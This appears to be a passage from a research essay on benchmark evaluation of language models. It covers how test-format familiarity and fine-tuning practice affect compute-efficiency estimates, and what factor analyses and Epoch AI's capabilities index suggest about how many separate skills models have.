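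MMLU questions normally list four options, and the model answers with a letter. In cloze evaluation, the model sees only the question, and researchers check which answer text it assigns the highest probability. Researchers usually test ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag this way, and the gap between old and new models on those tests was only 0.1 and 1.2 points, respectively. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, their lead fell to only 0.8 points in the cloze format.

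This is direct evidence that format can make multipliers differ. If tenfold compute added 20 points in either format, newer models would have a multiplier of about 1 on the cloze version of ARC-Challenge and about 4 on the multiple-choice version, even though both versions have the same questions and answers. Leaked questions are probably not the cause, because a model that had memorized the answers should do better in both formats.

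The cloze results also help address the concern that newer models may have gained little from practice because they were hard to fine-tune, not because they had already practised. Newer models have often trained on far more text than is compute-optimal for their size, and *Overtrained language models are harder to finetune* reports that extended pretraining can hurt the results of later training. Several newer models did get worse at the usual learning rate, and the researchers had to lower it. But choosing the best learning rate for each newer model moved the MMLU gap by only one point, and the cloze comparison involved no fine-tuning.

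Overtraining may also hide some real progress when old and new models score the same at equal training compute. A small model trained on more text than is compute-optimal should score below a compute-optimal model with the same training compute, yet the newer models scored about as well as the older ones. For example, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining compute, and it costs much less to run.

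### Practising for 24 benchmarks

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each pairing, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. The original models all came out before 2025 and had at most 14 billion parameters.

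Kendall's τ measures how far two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ across pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 before practice and 0.76 after, so agreement rose from about 76% of model pairs to 88%. It rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but their τ with each other was only 0.55 before practice, and it rose to 0.84 after.

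A single underlying dimension also accounted for more of the variation in scores after practice. Its share rose from 70% to 86% overall, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other dimensions may largely reflect how much each model had practised for particular tests.

That is plausible, but fine-tuning on up to 50,000 examples could also erase real differences. A model that was weak at mathematics because it had read little of it would learn what it lacked from the examples. Still, the practice does not seem to have simply created the agreement. Among models without instruction training, how well a model predicted new text *before* practice was a good guide to its benchmark ranking afterward, with an average τ of 0.78.

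Two benchmarks can rank models in the same order and still give different compute multipliers. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and size alone puts most pairs in the same order on any test. A new method could be worth 3 times the compute on one benchmark and 10 times on another while changing the order only of models that were already close.

### Practice by reinforcement learning

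Fine-tuning on example answers works less well for reasoning tests, because the result depends on whose reasoning the model imitates. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its MATH-500 score varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. Some tests, such as AIME, also have no official training set.

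Their alternative needs almost no training data:

1. Use reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, so that the model learns what the task requires.
2. Have the model answer each test question 32 times, and reward the attempts that agree with the most common answer.

The second step uses the test questions but not their answers. Changing the example in the first step moved the MATH-500 score by less than a point. The model also did almost as well on questions held out of the second step as on those it had practised on, so it was not just fitting particular questions. Across a range of models, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA scores rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

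Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. Those versions led by 27 points on average in the published scores, but the lead nearly vanished after every model had the same practice. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern on MATH-500. With practice, the base model rose from 0.6 to 40.5, while its reasoning-trained version fell from 50.0 to 46.3. The base model's initial score of 0.6 suggests that it was not responding as the test required, rather than getting nearly all of the mathematics wrong.

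The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the reasoning of a much stronger model and stayed ahead after practice. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that distillation can add reasoning ability that practice on the test does not supply.

The other gains may not have come only from familiarity. The scores before practice came from earlier papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice themselves and limited answers to about 3,000 tokens. That limit could lower the scores of models trained to reason at length, and longer answers accounted for most of Claude's gains in Ord's analysis. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also complete more than half of MATH-500's problems from memory, so rewarding its most common answers may have helped it recall solutions. The practice was also reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is close to the training whose value the experiment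 was meant to measure.

The clearest example of an unfamiliar task is a medical test in which models choose among four diagnoses using a patient's records. Practice raised Gemma-3-1B's score from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and brought two Qwen3 models to about the level of human doctors. But when the researchers skipped the first step, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because training rewarded unanimous answers whether or not they were right.

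### Familiarity or skill

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models scored higher mainly because they had practised more. This means that much of the apparent efficiency gain on MMLU came from familiarity with the format. Wang and Heckel say the practice questions were largely about reading comprehension, so 30 million tokens of them could hardly have taught the older models law or medicine. The older models must already have had the knowledge that MMLU tests. The cloze results, obtained without any practice, support this.

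For GSM8K, by contrast, the practice material was 600,000 worked mathematics problems, which can teach a model to solve problems as well as to lay out its answers. If newer models had become better at arithmetic reasoning by training on similar material in pretraining, then fine-tuning gave the older models the same improvement the comparison was meant to measure. The gap's disappearance would then show that the newer models' improvement came from this kind of material, but the improvement would still be real.

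Two other studies support the view that practice can build a skill. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Reasoning questions with answers made up a fifth of the text for some models and none of it for the baseline. They then post-trained all the models on reasoning examples. The baseline never caught up, even with more fine-tuning data, and at the end it trailed by 19% on the hardest benchmarks. If reasoning data taught only a format, later practice should have closed that gap. However, the baseline had seen far less reasoning text overall, and most of the tests covered the same subjects as the added data.

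Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer network on a much simpler task, following a chain of made-up facts. The network saw every fact on its own, but only some of them in worked chains. Practice on these chains also helped it use the facts it had only seen alone, as long as the training mix contained enough single facts. The network had learned something general about combining facts, although the test used the same format as the training.

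A developer who only wants a higher score saves compute whether the gain comes from familiarity with the test format or from skill. The distinction matters more for yearly rates. Familiarity with a format takes little training and can be gained only once, whereas skill could keep improving. Fine-tuning already did little for the newer models in 2024. A trend that includes the years when developers began training models on test formats would therefore overstate later progress.

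Testing models on tasks in a format that neither older nor newer ones had practised would help to separate the two explanations. If newer models had only learned the usual formats, they should lose their lead over older models with equal training compute, but if they had become better reasoners, they should keep some of it. The cloze comparisons come close to such a test for knowledge and common sense, and newer models showed no clear lead. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the paper has no similar comparison for GSM8K, where models already write out their answers.

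None of the three practice studies compares models from 2025 or 2026 with older ones in this way. Wang and Heckel include some 2025 models, but gave them practice instead of an unfamiliar task and did not hold training compute equal. Progress on unusual programming tasks did not accelerate in Epoch AI's WeirdML V2 data, which is weak evidence for the familiarity explanation. Equal practice is also hard to arrange for the strongest models, because many commercial developers do not let outsiders fine-tune their models easily. A surprise test would avoid that problem. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam whose tasks stay secret until the models take it, because announcing tasks in advance rewards preparation for those tasks.

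## What factor analysis says about the number of separate skills

Researchers use two related methods, principal component analysis and factor analysis, to estimate how many abilities a set of scores reflects. After every model had the same practice, a single dimension accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across 24 benchmarks. This seems hard to reconcile with compute multipliers that differ a hundredfold between benchmarks, because if models had only one ability, a technique that improved it would have the same multiplier on every benchmark.

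### Components and factors

In this invented example, four models take four tests.

| Model | Algebra | Logic | History | Trivia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 95 | 65 | 70 | 80 |

A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and is uncorrelated with the first. In the table, the first component weights every test equally, so it ranks the models by their average score. It accounts for 83% of the variation. The second adds the algebra and logic scores, subtracts the history and trivia scores, and accounts for the other 17%.

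Factor analysis instead treats each score as the result of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus an error that belongs to that test alone. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly its score depends on that ability. Principal component analysis has no separate error term, so the quirks of one test, such as an unusual answer format, end up in the components. With either method, researchers often check how many components or factors are larger than those in random data of the same shape. They then name each one by looking at which tests have the largest weights or loadings.

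Other skills can matter even when the first component is large. For example, models A and B have the same algebra score, but B scores 40 points higher in history.

### How many factors the studies found

Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models in 2023, using HELM, a large collection of tests. Ilić analysed two public leaderboards the same year, and Ilić and Gignac published a larger study in 2024. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal components to predict the scores of stronger models. Newer analyses include *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, Epoch AI, 2025), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*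 (2026). The figures for the three earliest studies come from summaries by Ruan and colleagues and by Kearns.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 34 tasks from HELM | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić, 2023 | – | Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE | One factor, 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | Open LLM Leaderboard | General factor, 66%, and a narrower one |
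| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | First component about 80%, first three about 97% |
| Epoch AI | – | Up to 39 benchmarks | First component about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor, 75% |
| Kearns | From a leaderboard of 4,576 | 19 reasoning tasks | Five factors, the largest with 72% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some are shares of all the variation and others only of the variation the tests have in common. Still, every study found that scores mostly rise and fall together, though the studies differ on what other factors there are. Burnell and colleagues named their factors reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, but their sample was small and the model fitted poorly by the usual standards. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the tests into abilities known from human psychology,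 such as quantitative knowledge, and could not get an acceptable fit. *ADELE technical blog* links the conflict between finding three factors and finding one partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover all the relevant abilities.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It cautions that a sample of models covering many years makes benchmarks look more alike, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

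Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. A curve based on size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which suggests that size only partly explains why scores move together.

Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities and scores follow S-shaped curves. The dominant factor disappeared, and the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Kearns credits this to separating size from ability, but a version with S-shaped curves and no information about size gave almost the same shares, 41% and 37%. The switch from straight lines to curves therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, so the number of large factors depends partly on which shape the model assumes.

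### Epoch AI's one-number scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale behind one of the yearly rates discussed earlier, assumes that each model has only one ability. It predicts each score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current version, which covers 264 models. Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows how many questions are faulty, the best achievable score counts as one.

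One number predicts most scores fairly well. In the 2025 version, Ho and colleagues found that the predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, and worse on GeoBench, the photograph-location test.

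Burnham found the same pattern in the second principal component. Its largest positive weights were on tests of operating a computer or carrying out long tasks, and its largest negative ones were on visual tests and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called the component "Claudiness". It was barely larger than a component from random data, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on coding.

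Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using tests from one field. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but a higher one in software engineering, 167.

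These gaps are small when converted into training compute. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a gap of about 0.7 to 0.8 units on the original scale. In the Llama families, ten times the compute added about 0.4 of those units, or roughly 10 points on the published index. Fable's 3-point lead in software engineering therefore corresponds to about twice the compute, and Astra's 6-point difference between mathematics and software engineering to about four times. This conversion is rough because it relies on older Llama models and Epoch AI has since changed its fitting method.

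Epoch AI scales its mathematics and software engineering indices to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so they cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering. They can still show changes in a developer's relative strengths. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Claude's weakness in mathematics may be fading. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics index was within a point of the general index.

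### Why one ability would give one multiplier

Suppose a model has a single ability, A, that rises with training compute C:

A = k × log₁₀ C + b.

A technique adds d to this ability. The score on test j is f_j(A), where f_j can be any curve that keeps rising. The old method matches the new score at the compute C′ for which

f_j(k × log₁₀ C′ + b) = f_j(k × log₁₀ C + b + d).

Because f_j keeps rising, equal scores require equal abilities. The terms inside the brackets must therefore be equal, which gives

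C′ / C = 10^(d/k).

The multiplier does not depend on the curve f_j, so it is the same on every test. If ability rises with compute along any curve other than a straight line, the multiplier can change with the amount of compute, but at a given amount it is still the same on every test.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two tests with equal difficulty but different slopes. Raising a model's capability from 145 to 150 raises its expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A technique that added those 5 points of capability would therefore raise the ARC-AGI score by more than twice as much as the WeirdML score. Extra compute that added 5 points would produce the same two gains, so the technique's multiplier would be the same on both tests.

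If there were only one ability, a test where extra compute barely raises scores (a flat baseline) would also gain little from a new technique. An unusually large multiplier on such a test therefore means that either the scores contain errors or the technique improves something that extra compute improves much less.

Two models can also rank in different orders on different tests. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH but lost to it on GSM8K. Similarly, training on synthetic text raised one phi model's programming score and lowered its trivia score. A single ability can't produce either result if scores on every test rise with that ability, even if they rise at different rates.

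If multipliers measured at the same compute differ by more than measurement error, the technique must affect more than one factor. The extra factor could be a broad skill, but it could also be familiarity with a question format or memory of leaked answers, either of which can raise one score without raising another.

### A technique that acts on two abilities

Now suppose that models have two abilities, reasoning and knowledge, and that tenfold compute raises each by one unit. A technique raises reasoning by 3 units and knowledge by 0.3. It is therefore worth 1,000 times the compute on a pure reasoning test and 2 times on a pure knowledge test. If a test gives reasoning a weight of w and knowledge a weight of 1 − w, the multiplier is

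10^(3w + 0.3(1 − w)).

| Weight on reasoning | Weight on knowledge | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 10% | about 540 |
| 50% | 50% | about 45 |
| 10% | 90% | about 4 |
| 0% | 100% | 2 |

The multipliers for the two tests with 90% and 10% weights on reasoning differ by a factor of about 145, although the technique and the models are the same. If reasoning had a weight between 40% and 60% in every test, the multipliers would range only from about 24 to 83.

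The calculation changes somewhat if compute improves the abilities at different rates. Suppose tenfold compute raises reasoning by only half a unit, but the technique is still worth 1,000 times the compute on pure reasoning and 2 times on pure knowledge. The multipliers on the 90% and 10% tests would then be about 320 and 3.

The formula also assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one. If a score instead depended only on the weaker of the two abilities, and they started out equal, the technique would be worth only 2 times the compute on any test that needs both. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which extends Epoch AI's scale to four abilities, tried a version in which a test needs all its skills at once. The calculation did not converge on an answer, so it is still unclear which assumption is right.

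### Estimates for separate skills

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, fitted a model of this kind to 12 benchmarks and 30 families of language models. It predicted best with three skills, which they named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Model size and the amount of training text affect each skill in the same way in every family, but each family has its own efficiency for each skill. Training models to follow instructions greatly improved that skill, had mixed effects on knowledge, and lowered reasoning in some families.

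*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to 285 models and found four skills. It again found that the chat versions in the Yi 1.5 family differed from the original models mainly in instruction following.

The published coefficients provide a check on the assumption that compute raises all skills equally. The table estimates how much extra compute a model would need to improve each skill by one standard deviation, the typical difference between model families. The calculation increases model size and training text by the same proportion.

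| Skill | From 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens | From 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 times | 5 times |
| Instruction following | 16 times | 7 times |
| Common sense | 5 times | 6 times |
| Logic and language puzzles | 6 times | 6 times |

For the smaller model, extra compute is a poor way to improve instruction following, so a technique that improves it directly will have a high multiplier. For the larger model, compute raises all four skills at similar rates, which is the assumption in the two-ability example. The figures for instruction following are the least certain because they depend on how strongly the effects of size and text reinforce each other.

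Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, defined the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from the scores. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on each. They then estimated the abilities of 15 models from the levels of demand each could handle. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length were better at quantitative and logical reasoning, and at understanding other people's thoughts and social situations. Different changes in training therefore seem to affect different abilities, though the reasoning models differed from the others in more than one way.

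### How leaderboards hide differences between techniques

The first factor can dominate even when multipliers vary widely, because developers usually improve many skills at once. Suppose one technique gains 3 powers of ten on reasoning and 0.3 on knowledge, and another gains 0.3 on reasoning and 3 on knowledge. If the effects add up, a model with both techniques gains 3.3 powers of ten on each.

If every old model on a leaderboard used neither technique and every new model used both, reasoning and knowledge would rise together perfectly, and the first component would account for all of the variation in ability. Yet each technique's multiplier on a pure test of reasoning would still differ from its multiplier on a pure test of knowledge by a factor of about 500. Factor analysis of the leaderboard could not reveal this difference, because no model uses only one technique.

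Differences in training compute have the same effect. Suppose compute varies between models with a standard deviation of one power of ten and raises both abilities equally. Suppose also that developers' methods typically shift reasoning by 0.3 powers of ten in one direction and knowledge by 0.3 in the other. The first component would then account for 1/(1 + 0.3²), or about 92%, of the variation in the two abilities, but a typical model's reasoning and knowledge would still differ by the equivalent of about a fourfold difference in compute.

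Burnham describes two possible explanations for the dominant component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success on every task, so anything that improves it helps everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Burnham treats Claude's specialisation as slight evidence for the contingent world, and suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained them for.

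Experiments that change one thing at a time provide stronger evidence. When Apple's researchers selected web pages for PIQA, the PIQA score rose but the TriviaQA score roughly halved. That rules out a purely deep world, where every improvement raises all abilities together, at least for data selection in models of that size. Some other techniques, such as a better optimiser, may still raise nearly all abilities together.

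### What limits the factor studies

The samples contain fewer independent models than they appear to. Many entries on public leaderboards are slightly modified copies of others, and Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason. Cai and colleagues counted 170 model families, but treated the original and instruction-trained versions of a model as separate. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, so the published models may not be representative.

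The benchmarks also resemble one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports loadings above 0.76 on the single factor for all ten benchmarks, and interprets this as a sign that many of them measure the same thing. A factor analysis of ten mathematics tests and one history test would be unlikely to find a separate factor for history. Even splitting one benchmark into two can change the result. Ho and colleagues point out that this would double the benchmark's weight in their index, although the questions would be the same.

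Missing scores are another problem. In the four-ability extension of Epoch AI's scale, only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. The resulting abilities covered abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests.

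This model predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. Some of the improvement may come from the human results in the data, since people do better than models on some puzzles and worse on science questions. The fourth ability may reflect the age of the tests more than a skill, because the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024.

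Factors can also change as training changes. If Anthropic's models keep catching up in mathematics, the component that Burnham named after them could weaken or change meaning. Factors also depend on how many are fitted. Maia Polo and colleagues found a clear instruction-following skill when they fitted three skills, but that interpretation failed with four. Zhou and colleagues warn that extracted factors depend strongly on the models and benchmarks in the sample. A count of factors therefore describes one collection of models and tests at one time, and a new technique can improve a skill that no earlier analysis had separated from the rest.
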